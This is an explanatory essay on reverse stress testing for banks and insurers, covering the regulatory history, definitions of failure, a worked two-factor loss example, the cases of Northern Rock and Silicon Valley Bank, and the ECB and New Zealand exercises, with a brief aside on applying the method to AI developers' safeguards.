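# Reverse Stress Testing: Reasoning Backward from a Defined Failure to Its Causes

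## What a reverse stress test is

A reverse stress test starts with a defined failure and identifies scenarios that would cause it. Banks and insurers are its main users. A bank might suppose that it has lost too much money to keep operating, then work back to the recessions, market crashes or wars that could have caused those losses. A forward stress test, the more familiar kind, starts with a scenario and estimates the damage it would do.

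The idea entered international banking guidance in 2009 with *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision*, published by the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets common standards for banks. The committee wrote it during the financial crisis. Banks had run forward stress tests for years, but the crisis was far worse than most of those tests had indicated. Among other remedies, the committee wanted banks to work out "what scenarios could challenge the viability of the bank".

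In 2026 the American authorities ran a forward stress test and the European authorities ran a reverse one. The Federal Reserve (2026), the central bank of the United States, tested how 32 large banks would fare in a recession in which unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%. Unemployment and property prices are risk factors, which are variables outside a firm's control that affect its losses. A scenario is a specified combination of events or risk-factor values, such as this recession. Once someone has chosen a scenario and a model of the bank, a forward test has a single result. The Federal Reserve estimated that the 32 banks would lose nearly $708 billion in total and that all of them could absorb their losses.

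The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. For its *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), it specified an amount of damage and required 110 banks to supply a geopolitical scenario that would cause it. Their answers included wars, sanctions, energy shortages and cyberattacks, in many combinations.

A reverse stress test starts from a failure and looks for its causes, but the arithmetic usually still runs from recession to loss. The analyst calculates the losses for a great many hypothetical recessions and keeps the ones that end in failure.

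### Capital and the CET1 ratio

Both authorities measured damage in capital. A bank funds its loans partly with borrowed money, mostly deposits and bonds, and partly with its own money, called capital, which comes from shareholders and profits it has kept. For example, a bank might have 100 million of loans, funded by 92 million of deposits and 8 million of capital. If borrowers fail to repay 5 million, shareholders bear the loss and depositors are still safe, but a loss of 10 million wipes out the capital and leaves the bank unable to repay all its depositors. Dzezulskis, Libertucci and McPhilemy (2026), in *Understanding the EU banking sector’s capital framework*, explain that supervisors make banks hold more capital than they would choose to, so that unexpected losses fall on shareholders except in very unlikely scenarios.

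The usual yardstick is the CET1 ratio:

CET1 ratio = Common Equity Tier 1 capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

Common Equity Tier 1 is the highest-quality capital, mainly ordinary shares and retained profits. Risk-weighted assets are the bank's loans and other holdings, each weighted by its risk, so that a safe government bond counts for less than a loan to a struggling company. In the Federal Reserve's test, the 32 banks' combined ratio of this capital to risk-weighted assets fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, against a required minimum of 4.5%. The ECB told its banks to find a scenario that would lower the ratio by at least 300 basis points, or three percentage points, for example from 13% to 10%.

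### A bank with two risk factors

Suppose that a bank's losses depend on just two things, unemployment and property prices. The bank loses 3 billion for each standard deviation by which unemployment rises, and 4 billion for each standard deviation by which property prices fall. (A standard deviation measures how far a variable typically strays from its average. Counting in standard deviations puts unemployment and property prices on one scale, on which a move of one is unremarkable and a move of five is extraordinary.) Write u for the rise in unemployment and p for the fall in property prices. The loss in billions is then

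L = 3u + 4p

The bank counts as having failed when L reaches 15, which is its stated failure point. The number is arbitrary, but it can be tied to the ECB's exercise. If the bank has 65 billion of CET1 capital and 500 billion of risk-weighted assets, its CET1 ratio is 13%. A loss of 15 billion leaves 50 billion of capital and, if risk-weighted assets don't change, a ratio of 10%.

A forward test of this bank is one line of arithmetic. If unemployment rises by two standard deviations and property prices fall by one, the bank loses 6 + 4 = 10 billion and survives with 5 billion to spare. A reverse test starts from the 15 and looks for values of u and p that produce it. Here are three that do, under the forward scenario for comparison:

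| Rise in unemployment (u) | Fall in property prices (p) | Loss from unemployment | Loss from property | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 10 (survives) |
| 5 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 (fails) |
| 0 | 3.75 | 0 | 15 | 15 (fails) |
| 1.8 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 9.6 | 15 (fails) |

The scenario (5, 0) is a collapse in the labour market alone, (0, 3.75) is a crash in property prices alone, and (1.8, 2.4) combines smaller versions of both. On a graph with axes u and p, all three lie on the line 3u + 4p = 15, as do infinitely many other points. Every scenario on or beyond this line reaches the failure point, and together these scenarios form the failure set.

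Many pairs of numbers have the same weighted sum, so the sum alone can't identify the pair. The ambiguity grows with the number of risk factors. The Federal Reserve lists eight key variables for its 2026 scenario, and an analyst who knew only the resulting loss could choose seven of them with some freedom and still adjust the eighth to match that loss. Sparviero and Viola (2026), in *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios*, face the same problem when they reconstruct a market crash from a single condition, which "uncountably many configurations" satisfy.

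Most scenarios in the failure set are also useless. For example, the scenario (20, 20) ruins the bank, but no manager would learn anything from it. A reverse stress test therefore needs a rule for choosing among the scenarios that cause failure. A common rule is to choose the most likely one, but applying it to this bank requires the probability of each combination of u and p, which the loss formula does not include.

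### Three decisions

Anyone who runs a reverse stress test has to decide what counts as failure, how scenarios map to outcomes, and which of the failing scenarios deserve attention. The definition that Zhou and Nolde (2024), in *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas*, take over from earlier work fits all three into one line:

m(ℓ) = the x that maximises f(x | L ≥ ℓ), where L = g(x)

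Here x is a scenario, a list of changes in the risk factors. The function g turns a scenario into a loss L, and ℓ is the loss that counts as failure. The expression f(x | L ≥ ℓ) is the probability density of the scenario given a loss of at least ℓ, so it measures how likely the scenario is relative to other scenarios that cause failure. The chosen scenario m(ℓ) is the one with the highest density. An analyst has to choose ℓ, g and the rule "take the maximum", and could choose each differently.

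Choosing ℓ is harder than it looks, because a firm can fail well before its capital runs out. This can happen when others in the market lose confidence in the firm and refuse to deal with it, as *How to do reverse stress testing* (2020) from the ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, points out. If other banks stopped lending to the example bank once it had lost 10 billion, the scenario (2, 1) would count as a failure instead of a survival. The legal definitions of failure for banks and insurers are a separate subject.

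Even an official threshold can be misstated when it is turned into a formula. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull, 2026) builds a mathematical version of the ECB's exercise and represents the 300-basis-point fall in the CET1 ratio by setting the threshold at 97% of the bank's starting ratio. For a bank that starts at 13%, this is a fall of 0.39 percentage points, about an eighth of what the ECB asked for. The method works with any threshold below the starting ratio, so the error is easy to correct, but a bank that copied the formula would be studying a much smaller fall.

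Most of the work goes into the mapping g. In the example it consists of the numbers 3 and 4. For real loans, Hurlin and colleagues need a chain of models. The scenario changes the probability that each borrower defaults and the share of the loan that the bank then loses. These produce a loss for the whole portfolio, which changes the CET1 ratio. A recession also raises the ratio's denominator, risk-weighted assets, because it makes the surviving loans riskier. Zhou and Nolde studied currency portfolios that the bank valued with an internal model. They had only the model's past results, so they had to estimate the link between exchange rates and losses.

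An error in the mapping can make a bank look safer than it is. Suppose the example bank's model puts the loss from property at 2 billion per standard deviation when the truth is 4 billion. According to the model, property prices alone must fall by 7.5 standard deviations to ruin the bank, when a fall of 3.75 would be enough. The ECB warns that if a bank needs an implausibly extreme scenario to reach the target, it may be a low-risk bank, or its model may not respond enough to the scenario.

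The sources disagree about which scenarios deserve attention. Hurlin and colleagues, like Zhou and Nolde, look for the most probable failing scenario, though they also collect others that are nearly as probable but involve different events. The ECB asked each bank for the scenario most relevant and material to its own case, and said explicitly that this need not be the most likely one. Both rules seem defensible. A bank that wants to know how close it is to ruin needs probabilities, while a bank that wants to know where it is unusually exposed may learn more from a less likely event that hits its largest business.

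### Sensitivity analysis, prescribed scenarios and premortems

Sensitivity analysis changes an input and measures the effect on the output, usually without specifying what event would cause the change. The Basel Committee gives the example of share prices that fall by 10%, 20% and 30%. Increasing the change until the firm fails is not enough for a reverse stress test, because changing one input at a time can miss combinations that would also cause failure. For the two-factor bank, this procedure would find (5, 0) by raising unemployment alone and (0, 3.75) by lowering property prices alone. It would miss (1.8, 2.4), where unemployment rises by little more than a third of the amount that would ruin the bank if property prices stayed the same.

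According to ICAEW's guidance, stretching existing assumptions until the forecast "breaks" is not sufficient, and a firm should consider combinations of circumstances, including ones its managers had not thought of. Practice is looser, and ICAEW's own 2020 guide describes managers working out how far revenue would have to fall before the company ran out of cash, which is close to the approach the other guidance calls insufficient.

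A prescribed scenario combines several risk factors. Supervisors want it to be "severe but plausible", and somebody has to judge both. The Basel Committee found that, before the financial crisis, the scenarios banks called severe typically produced losses no larger than a quarter's earnings, and that boards and senior managers often dismissed anything more extreme as implausible. A reverse stress test removes that excuse because it assumes the bank fails. But a bank that would rather not act on the result can still choose a scenario so outlandish that nobody feels obliged to.

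Passing a prescribed test is also weak evidence that a bank would survive similar scenarios. The example bank survives (2, 1) but fails in (1.8, 2.4), where unemployment rises by less. But a common scenario lets a supervisor compare banks, and the Federal Reserve uses its test results in part to set how much capital each large bank must hold. The ECB's 110 banks each designed their own scenario, so their results are much harder to compare.

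Some methods called reverse stress tests are borderline cases. Sparviero and Viola describe their method as running from loss to scenario, but their calculation starts with a prescribed fall in one asset class, such as American shares, and fills in the most likely movements of the others. This makes the scenario more coherent, but it is a scenario of failure only if someone has already worked out how large a fall would cause one.

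A premortem also reasons backward from failure, but without the mathematics. Before a project starts, the team imagines that it has failed and writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein described the technique in *Performing a Project Premortem* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2007), contrasting it with an ordinary review, in which the team asks what might go wrong. He intended it partly to make it safe for people with doubts to voice them while the plan can still change. The evidence on how well it works is thin. A premortem needs no stated failure point and no model that connects a cause to the size of a loss, so the team can list reasons without showing that any of them would be enough to make the project fail. The boundary with reverse stress testing is not sharp, because some banks build their tests largely on expert judgement, but even then the bank should be able to say what it means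 by failure and argue that its scenario would lead to it.

One could ask the same question of an AI developer, starting from a specific catastrophe and identifying the conditions under which the company's safeguards would fail to prevent it. Capital rules make a bank's shareholders bear the first losses, but an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the company, so they have a stake in the answer even if the developer never asks the question.

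## What counts as failure under the rules for banks and insurers

In the example, a loss of 15 billion counted as the bank's failure because somebody chose that number. Real firms have to choose one too. The British rules that have required reverse stress tests since 2010 describe failure as the point at which the market loses confidence in a firm and it can no longer do business, but they don't specify the size of the loss.

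The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then supervised British banks and insurers, had the idea before the financial crisis. Brough (2017), in *Stress Testing*, recalls that a 2005 FSA discussion paper listed a reverse stress test, meant to explore a firm's "point of failure". The FSA proposed a rule only after Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, collapsed in 2007. According to the news report *FSA plans reverse stress tests*, the FSA considered firms' existing tests too weak to prevent a repeat. The scenarios were often very short and took little account of long market disruptions, and most firms had not seriously challenged their own business models. The final rule came in December 2009, and firms had 12 months to comply (Langton, 2009, *FSA introduces reverse stress testing requirement*).

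### The text of the rule

The rule is known as SYSC 20, after its chapter in the FSA's handbook. Its text is still in the rulebook of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), under the title *Reverse stress testing*. The PRA took over the supervision of banks and insurers in 2013. SYSC 20 covered banks, building societies, most insurers and the larger investment firms, such as those with at least £10 billion under management.

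Each firm had to test its business plan "to failure" by identifying a range of circumstances that would make the plan unviable and assessing how likely they were. If the risk of failure was unacceptably high compared with the firm's risk appetite, the amount of risk it is willing to run, the firm had to take measures to prevent or reduce that risk. The board or senior management had to approve the test at least once a year.

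The FSA's guidance defined failure as the point at which the market loses confidence in a firm and the firm can't carry out its business as a result. This might happen when a large share of its counterparties (the firms it trades with and borrows from) refuse to deal with it, or when its shareholders refuse to provide new capital. By this definition, a crash in the share price isn't a failure by itself, because the firm may still be able to do business. According to the guidance, a firm can fail well before it runs out of money.

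The definition of failure matters a great deal for the example bank, which has 65 billion of capital. Suppose again that its lenders would withdraw their funding after a loss of 10 billion.

| Failure point | Loss that reaches it (billions) | Fall in property prices that would be enough alone (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders lose confidence | 10 | 2.5 |
| CET1 ratio falls to 10% | 15 | 3.75 |
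| Capital runs out | 65 | 16.25 |

A fall of 16.25 standard deviations is so implausible that a bank that equates failure with insolvency might conclude that property prices can't ruin it. The confidence definition's weakness is that the 10 billion is a guess. The bank can calculate the other two figures from its accounts, but it has to estimate how much bad news its lenders will tolerate, which may change from week to week.

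### How the FSA expected firms to run the test

In 2010 the FSA held question-and-answer sessions for firms preparing their first tests, and it published the answers in *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011). The rule itself is short, and the answers give firms something closer to a procedure for following it.

A firm could begin its analysis from a cause, a consequence or an impact. As an example of a cause, the FSA suggested market participants noticing that the firm is overexposed to a risky sector. The consequence might be that counterparties refuse to deal with it or offer only ruinous terms. The impact might be that it can't take on new business and its revenue dries up. A real failure runs in that order, but an analyst can start with the counterparties' refusal and work out both what provoked it and what it would lead to.

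The scenario had to cause failure even after the firm had used every available management action. (A management action is a step the firm could take during the stress to limit the damage, such as selling a subsidiary.) A fixed loss therefore can't define the failure set, because two scenarios with the same initial loss can have different outcomes. Suppose the example bank fails at a loss of 15 billion and owns a property business that it could normally sell for a gain of 3 billion. If unemployment alone rises by five standard deviations, the bank loses 15 billion, sells the business and survives with a net loss of 12 billion. If property prices alone fall by 3.75 standard deviations, the bank also loses 15 billion, but it fails because nobody wants to buy a property business in a property crash.

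Once a firm had found such a scenario, it was supposed to look for ways to survive it. It could strengthen an existing management action or prepare a new one. The example bank might sell its property business while there were still buyers. The FSA was also interested in scenarios that a firm survived but that exposed serious problems.

Firms had to start with a wide set of scenarios and narrow it to the most relevant, severe and plausible ones. The FSA wanted the most likely of the scenarios that cause failure, however unlikely they were in absolute terms. A firm could rank its scenarios by likelihood without giving a probability for any of them. This meant it didn't have to invent figures for events that have never happened, but the board needs a rough idea of the probability to decide whether the risk is unacceptably high, as the rule requires. If a property crash ranks above a collapse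 in the labour market, the board still doesn't know whether the crash is a one-in-20 or a one-in-2,000 event.

The horizon was three to five years, but firms also had to consider fast failures. The discovery of a large internal fraud, for instance, could destroy confidence within days. The FSA also accepted scenarios that a test based only on large losses would probably miss, in which a firm slowly fails because it takes too little risk and loses its business to bolder competitors.

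The results did not directly determine how much capital a firm had to hold. The FSA described the exercise as internal risk management and said it wanted to know what firms thought their weaknesses were. A test could still lead to higher capital requirements if it exposed poor governance or a risk that the firm's capital assessment had missed. The FSA also planned to compare the submissions to see whether a single event, such as the collapse of a shared service provider, could cause several firms to fail.

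### The British rules today

The definition of failure has barely changed. In August 2015 the PRA put the requirement for banks into its own rulebook, in a chapter also titled *Reverse Stress Testing*. The chapter has the same duty to test the business plan to failure and the same annual approval. The PRA then removed banks and investment firms from SYSC 20 but kept insurers in it.

The PRA's guidance on the bank rule is *The Internal Capital Adequacy Assessment Process (ICAAP)* (2025), named after a bank's own assessment of how much capital it needs. This version, which takes effect in January 2027, repeats the FSA's definition of failure almost word for word but softens one expectation. A firm "could" consider scenarios in which a major counterparty fails or a major market participant's failure disrupts the market, whereas under SYSC 20 it "should". The PRA can still make a bank act on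 a risk of failure that its reverse stress test has revealed.

Small domestic deposit takers, the PRA's category for smaller banks and building societies that operate mainly in Britain, will have lighter duties from the same date. Under the PRA's *The Internal Capital Adequacy Assessment Process (ICAAP)* (2026), they must run the test at least every two years. The PRA accepts that they often can't carry out a full quantitative test, so they may instead describe the events that could ruin them, the remedies available and the measures that could prevent or reduce the damage. If the result is poor, the supervisor can ask for an improved version the following year. Allowing a description seems reasonable, since a small bank with one main line of business may learn more from a careful written account than from a model it can't maintain. But a description without numbers can't show that the events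 would be enough to make the bank fail, so the supervisor may still ask the bank to estimate the level of financial resources at which it would fail.

The PRA published separate guidance on climate risk in December 2025, supervisory statement 5/25, *Enhancing banks’ and insurers’ approaches to managing climate-related risks*. It changed its policy on reverse stress testing after a consultation with firms. Piasecki and Harris (2026), in *PRA Supervisory Statement 5/25 (SS5/25)*, write that the PRA now expects firms with material climate risks to consider whether a reverse stress test would be useful, so a firm can decide against running one.

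### European and international rules for banks

The Basel Committee's 2009 principles were more flexible than the British rule. They listed breaches of capital ratios, illiquidity and insolvency as examples of outcomes a bank might start from, so a bank could follow the principles without considering confidence.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common rules for bank supervisors in the EU, found in its review for *Guidelines on institutions stress testing* (2018) that only a few national authorities required reverse stress tests. Those that did often wanted them only for recovery planning, in which a bank works out how it would restore its finances after a severe shock.

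Under the 2018 guidelines, a bank can start from the point at which its business model becomes unviable, much as in Britain. It can also start from the point at which it is "failing or likely to fail", a legal term from the EU's law on failing banks. A bank meets that test if, now or in the near future, it breaks the conditions of its licence badly enough to lose it, owes more than it owns, can't pay its debts on time, or needs extraordinary public support. The legal definition is more precise, but an authority has to declare the bank failing or likely to fail, so a bank that uses this definition is partly predicting its supervisor's decision.

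The EBA still lists the 2018 guidelines as applicable. In June 2026 it published a revision of a different document, which is addressed to supervisors. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA updates SREP guidelines* (2026) describes the revision as an update, applying from January 2027, to the common procedures for reviewing banks and for supervisory stress tests.

### Insurers and clearing houses

In *FSA Consultation Paper 08/24* (2009), its response to the consultation on the British rule, The Actuarial Profession, the actuaries' professional body, argued that the FSA had made no case for including insurers. An insurer can stop selling policies and spend years paying the claims on its old ones, which is known as run-off. Many insurers were already in run-off, and this had not generally stopped them from dealing with reinsurers and other counterparties. Capital rules also required life insurers to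 consider the cost of closing down. The actuaries thought the name "reverse stress test" was misleading and preferred "business model stress test".

They had a point about the difference from banks, because most of an insurer's customers can't withdraw their money at short notice, so a loss of confidence harms it more slowly. The FSA still applied the rule to insurers. It told them in 2011 that their failure point was also a loss of confidence, and that an adverse audit opinion or the withdrawal of their authorisation might start an unstoppable decline towards that point. It is unclear, though, what business plan an insurer already in run-off still has that could fail.

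Solvency II, the EU's regime for insurers since 2016, requires an insurer to hold enough capital to survive a year so bad that it should occur only once in 200 years. The insurer must also carry out an Own Risk and Solvency Assessment, in which it works out its overall capital needs from its own risks and plans. It can include a reverse stress test in this assessment, but that test starts by assuming that the insurer has failed, either because its capital was not enough or for some other reason. The FSA saw no explicit link between its reverse stress test and the one-in-200 standard.

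The PRA's 2019 stress test of life insurers included a partial reverse stress test. According to Milliman's *Life Insurance Stress Test 2019* (2020), one scenario, which the PRA labelled a reverse stress, combined a fixed economic shock with an X% fall in death rates. Fewer deaths raise costs for an insurer that has promised to pay pensions for life. Because X was the only unknown, the exercise was closer to sensitivity analysis than to a search through combinations of events.

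A new EU directive will require many insurers to prepare recovery plans from January 2027, and EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, must specify the range of scenarios for them. A recovery scenario has to bring the insurer close to failure but leave it able to recover, whereas a reverse stress test starts from failure itself. The PRA nevertheless lets banks use their reverse stress tests as a starting point for recovery scenarios.

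Failure is easier to measure for a clearing house, which stands between the buyer and seller in a trade and uses money paid in by its members to cover the loss if either defaults. EU technical standards of 2013 require it to look for market conditions in which its resources would not cover those losses, including conditions more extreme than it considers plausible, whereas the FSA told banks to consider only plausible scenarios. The difference makes sense because a clearing house exists to absorb defaults and needs to know exactly when its resources would run out, even if it never expects that to happen.

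### Northern Rock in 2007

Northern Rock's failure is hard to capture with any definition based on capital. On 25 July 2007 the bank raised its interim dividend by about 30%, because it expected to have more capital than its regulator would require. On 9 August the markets in which it borrowed seized up. On 14 September the British authorities announced that the Bank of England would lend to it, and said that the FSA judged it solvent and that it held more capital than the rules required. Customers queued to withdraw their savings that day. The queues ended after the government guaranteed their deposits on 17 September, and the state took ownership of the bank in February 2008.

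On the day of the run, Northern Rock had not breached its capital requirement and its supervisor judged it solvent, but it could not fund itself without the central bank. If it had run a reverse stress test aimed at its capital ratio, it would have looked mainly at how many mortgage borrowers would have to default, and how far house prices would have to fall, to cause a breach. The answer would probably have been a housing crash far worse than anything its managers expected. If the test had defined failure as insolvency instead, the bank would still have looked mainly at its mortgages, but for an even worse crash.

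A search that began with loss of confidence would have led to the bank's funding. Retail deposits made up less than a quarter of its liabilities in mid-2007, and most of the rest came from financial markets, including sales of bonds backed by its mortgages. The obvious scenario was that those markets would close for several months.

The British rule might still not have saved Northern Rock. Its directors told Parliament afterwards that they could not have foreseen all their funding markets closing at once. The 2011 guidance let firms drop scenarios they considered implausible, and the directors would probably have dropped this one.

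### Silicon Valley Bank in 2023

Silicon Valley Bank's parent company reported a CET1 ratio of about 12% at the end of 2022, against a minimum of 4.5%. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-dated bonds, which lose market value when interest rates rise. Accounting rules allowed it to value bonds it meant to hold to maturity at roughly what it had paid for them. As a result, its reported capital did not reflect about $15 billion of losses on these bonds, which was nearly as much as the group's total equity of about $16 billion.

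On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of the deposits the bank had held at the end of 2022. California's banking regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

The bank never breached its minimum capital ratio before the run, since the $1.8 billion loss would have left the ratio above 10%. Whether it was insolvent depends on the definition. It was comfortably solvent with its bonds at book value, but at market prices its equity had almost disappeared. It was clearly insolvent in the sense of being unable to pay, because it had a negative cash balance of nearly $1 billion by the evening of 9 March.

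These definitions would have sent the two banks to look for quite different scenarios:

| Failure defined as | Northern Rock | Silicon Valley Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a capital ratio | A wave of mortgage defaults | Defaults by technology companies, or a forced sale of bonds |
| Insolvency | A larger wave of mortgage defaults | At market prices, a further small rise in interest rates |
| Loss of confidence | The closure of its funding markets | A run by customers whose deposits were mostly uninsured |

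Northern Rock is a strong case for the British definition of failure as a loss of confidence, but Silicon Valley Bank is a less clear one. Its bond losses gave depositors a good reason to run, and a test of solvency at market prices would have identified those losses. A bank that looked only for a loss of confidence could have blamed a false rumour or a cyberattack and never examined its bonds. The British definition covers both failures, but it is useful only if the firm also asks what would destroy confidence, and the answer may well be insolvency at market prices.

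### Letting a firm define its own failure

The FSA told firms to decide for themselves what counts as the failure of their business model. A firm that wants to avoid uncomfortable findings could set the failure point so far away that only a ridiculous scenario reaches it, as the example bank does if it counts only the loss of all 65 billion as failure. Or it could choose a collapse of the whole financial system, for which nobody would blame its managers and in which the government would probably intervene. The FSA had seen this attitude before. *FSA plans reverse stress tests* describes managers who felt able to handle moderate events and expected public authorities to step in during severe ones.

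The firm controls the failure point, sets the risk appetite against which it judges the result, and ranks the scenarios. The FSA required it to record how it chose the final scenarios, but not which ones it had dismissed as too unlikely. A supervisor could therefore receive a well-documented selection without seeing a scenario that should have been included.

Supervisors reply that the firm's freedom to define failure has limits. It must base its definition on a loss of confidence, not solely on a shortage of money. The supervisor can send back poor work and may ask the firm to state the level of financial resources at which it would fail, which makes an evasive definition easier to spot. Under SYSC 20, the FSA could also impose its own measures if the firm's were inadequate and the firm's failure would threaten the FSA's objectives. Because the result doesn't directly raise capital requirements,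 a firm has less to lose from an honest answer.

That last point also means that a firm has less to lose from a careless one. Finance Train's *FSA Proposed Changes to Reverse Stress Testing* notes that the FSA ruled out a "zero-failure" regime, so a firm may find a way it could be ruined and decide to accept the risk. The safeguards depend on supervisors who know the business well enough to notice what is missing. The EBA's 2018 review gives some reason for doubt, because in many instances supervisors told it that banks still had not properly integrated stress testing of any kind into senior managers' decisions, and that their scenarios were not severe enough.

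A supervisor can also define the failure itself, as the ECB did with its target of a 300-basis-point fall in the CET1 capital ratio. A common target is harder for banks to evade, but this one would have led Northern Rock to examine losses on its mortgages rather than the loss of funding that brought it down.

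## What reverse stress tests of banks have found

Only the bank and its supervisor see the results of most reverse stress tests. The central banks of the euro area and New Zealand are unusual in having published results for groups of banks, though they did not name the banks.

### The target and rules of the euro area test

The ECB based its target, a fall of at least 300 basis points in the CET1 ratio, on past crises. When banking sectors in the EU lost capital in a given year over the past 15 to 20 years, the median loss was around 225 to 250 basis points, somewhat less than the target. About 20% of the 110 banks chose a fall of more than 300 basis points.

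Banks had to consider three ways a geopolitical event could harm them: by frightening investors and disrupting financial markets, by damaging trade and the wider economy, or by threatening safety and security, for instance through a war or a cyberattack. Banks could assume that central banks would change interest rates, but not that governments would provide support they had not already approved. Without that limit on government support, a bank could have relied on a rescue, as some managers told the FSA they did before the financial crisis.

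The ECB doesn't use the results to set its guidance on how much capital each bank should hold above its requirements. But it may count poor work on the exercise against a bank when it reviews the bank's governance, and this can raise the bank's capital requirements.

### What the banks chose

Each bank could name up to five trigger events. The most common were military conflicts, disruptions to supply chains and energy, sanctions, a loss of economic confidence, political instability and cyberattacks. Banks often mentioned an escalation of the war in Ukraine, trade disputes between China and the United States, and tension in the Taiwan Strait. About a quarter mentioned a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

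These figures are not a forecast, because the banks did not have to choose the most likely scenario. They also can't show that geopolitics is the greatest danger to banks, because the ECB allowed only geopolitical scenarios.

The banks' scenarios differed more in their triggers than in the losses that followed. Most banks expected losses to come mainly from ordinary lending, through defaults or lower interest income. Banks with large trading businesses also expected to lose fees and trading income. According to KPMG (2026), which advises banks on ECB supervision, energy prices were the main link between the trigger and the losses in many scenarios. Higher energy costs bankrupted companies and put people out of work, and both then defaulted on their loans.

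Fighting broke out in the Gulf in late February 2026 and moved oil and gas prices. KPMG writes that most banks had settled their scenarios well before then and that their focus on energy "looked prescient". This is weak evidence of foresight, since energy was an obvious worry after the 2022 gas crisis. The conflict also disrupted supplies of helium, urea and synthetic polymers, but few banks had the data to work out which of their borrowers would suffer.

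### Why some banks needed extreme shocks

The ECB compared the shocks in each scenario with the historical record and found that some banks needed much larger shocks than others to reach the same 300 basis points. Either these banks were safer or their models were not sensitive enough.

If the example bank's model understates its property losses by half, the bank reports that property prices would have to fall by 7.5 standard deviations to make it fail, although a fall of 3.75 would be enough. A bank with an accurate model and half as much to lose on property would also report 7.5, so the two submissions would look the same.

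A supervisor can tell the two apart by comparing each model's predictions with the bank's losses in a real downturn, or with other banks' models of similar loans. The ECB found models that responded unusually strongly or weakly to the economy, and some that unexpectedly predicted a decline in loan losses. In other cases, it saw no clear connection between a bank's simulation and the loans most exposed to geopolitical events.

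An insensitive model is a problem in both forward and reverse tests, but a supervisor is more likely to question the absurd scenario it produces in a reverse test than the reassuringly small loss it produces in a forward test.

### Funding and cyberattacks

The ECB set a target only for capital, but it also asked banks how their chosen scenario would affect their liquidity, their ability to meet payments as they fall due. The usual measure is the liquidity coverage ratio, which compares a bank's cash and easily sold assets with the cash it would lose in a month of stress. The minimum is 100%. In the banks' projections, the median ratio fell from 186% to 163% over a year.

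Several banks expected no meaningful strain on their liquidity despite the large loss of capital. The ECB considered this a weakness, because past crises suggest that capital losses and liquidity strain usually occur together. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew a quarter of its deposits in a day after it announced a loss that would have lowered its CET1 ratio by about two percentage points at most. They had other reasons to run, including much larger losses on other bonds, which the bank had disclosed but not deducted from its capital. Still, a bank that loses three percentage points in a geopolitical crisis should probably expect some of its lenders to withdraw their money. Liquidity in foreign currencies was a particular weak spot. Some banks projected liquidity ratios below 100% in those currencies, while others projected little or no change.

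Banks also listed the operational disruptions that might accompany their scenario. Cyberattacks appeared on 86 lists, and 57 banks named them as the main disruption. The next most common item, with 44 banks, was a failure of services from outside providers. Operational disruptions did not count towards the 300 basis points, so a bank could list a cyberattack without estimating its cost. Naming cyberattacks as the main disruption therefore does not show that one would ruin the bank. The 24 banks that did not list cyberattacks did not necessarily ignore the risk, as several of them assumed attacks on outside infrastructure that hurt the bank through loan losses.

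### The same remedies at the same time

The ECB asked what management actions the banks would take. Many gave the same answers:

| Management action | Share of banks |
|---|---|
| Suspend dividends or cut other distributions | 59% |
| Reduce or stop new business | 50% |
| Tighten lending criteria | 47% |
| Cut costs | 44% |
| Sell portfolios or other assets | 40% |
| Reprice deposits or loans | 39% |
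| Raise new capital | 22% |

Most of these actions look reasonable for one bank, but 44 of the 110 banks (40%) would be trying to sell assets in the same crisis, when buyers are scarce. The ECB criticised plans to sell loans at "ambitious prices" and to raise capital in bad markets. Banks can cut dividends on their own, but some had not considered how investors would react. If half the banks also stopped new lending, they could deepen the recession that was causing their losses.

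No bank could have discovered this by itself, because its own plan doesn't include what the other banks intend to do. This is arguably the most useful finding of the exercise. It came from comparing the banks' answers, and a supervisor could also compare the management actions in a forward test.

The ECB measured the fall of 300 basis points before any management action. Under the FSA's stricter version, a scenario counted as failure only if the firm still failed after doing everything it could. Under the ECB's rules, a bank with optimistic plans could reach the target and then report that it would recover much of the loss. Some banks did not estimate the effect of their actions at all.

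### New Zealand in 2024

The Reserve Bank of New Zealand set a different failure point, which was capital below the regulatory minimum. It asked banks for severe but plausible scenarios that would push their capital that low (*Geopolitical tensions highlighted as risk to financial stability*, 2024). According to Adams-Kane's *Exploring vulnerabilities through reverse stress testing* (2024), each bank chose a scenario suited to its own weaknesses, estimated the effect on its capital, and then made the scenario milder or harsher until the result roughly matched the target.

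Thirteen banks took part, according to Good Returns' *Banks asses what stressors could destroy capital buffers* (2024). The triggers they considered included geopolitical conflict, an earthquake, a volcanic eruption near Auckland, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease and another pandemic. Some also considered a cyberattack or the withdrawal of insurance cover, which can leave a lender with uninsured property as security. Several concluded that a combination of events was the most likely way for them to breach the minimum.

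These banks could choose other kinds of event, so their interest in geopolitics is more informative than that of the euro area banks. Adams-Kane writes that a majority included some form of geopolitical event. At the press conference recorded in the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Financial stability at a glance*, the deputy governor, Christian Hawkesby, said that six of the 13 banks had made geopolitics a key element. Both statements can be true if geopolitics played only a minor part in some banks' scenarios.

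The economic shocks varied widely. Unemployment rose to 8% in the mildest scenario and 18% in the harshest, while the fall in GDP ranged from 3% to 24%. Good Returns points out that unemployment in New Zealand had reached 11.2% in 1991, so 8% does not look very severe. A bank that assumed 8% might have had little capital above the minimum, or it might have added another shock, such as an earthquake. A bank that needed GDP to fall by 24% might have been very safe or had an insensitive model. The published ranges don't link the scenarios to particular banks, so an outsider can't tell which explanation is right.

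The banks' remedies were much like those in the euro area. They planned to cut dividends and costs, tighten lending, reprice loans and give existing borrowers longer to repay.

### A fixed loss and a breached minimum

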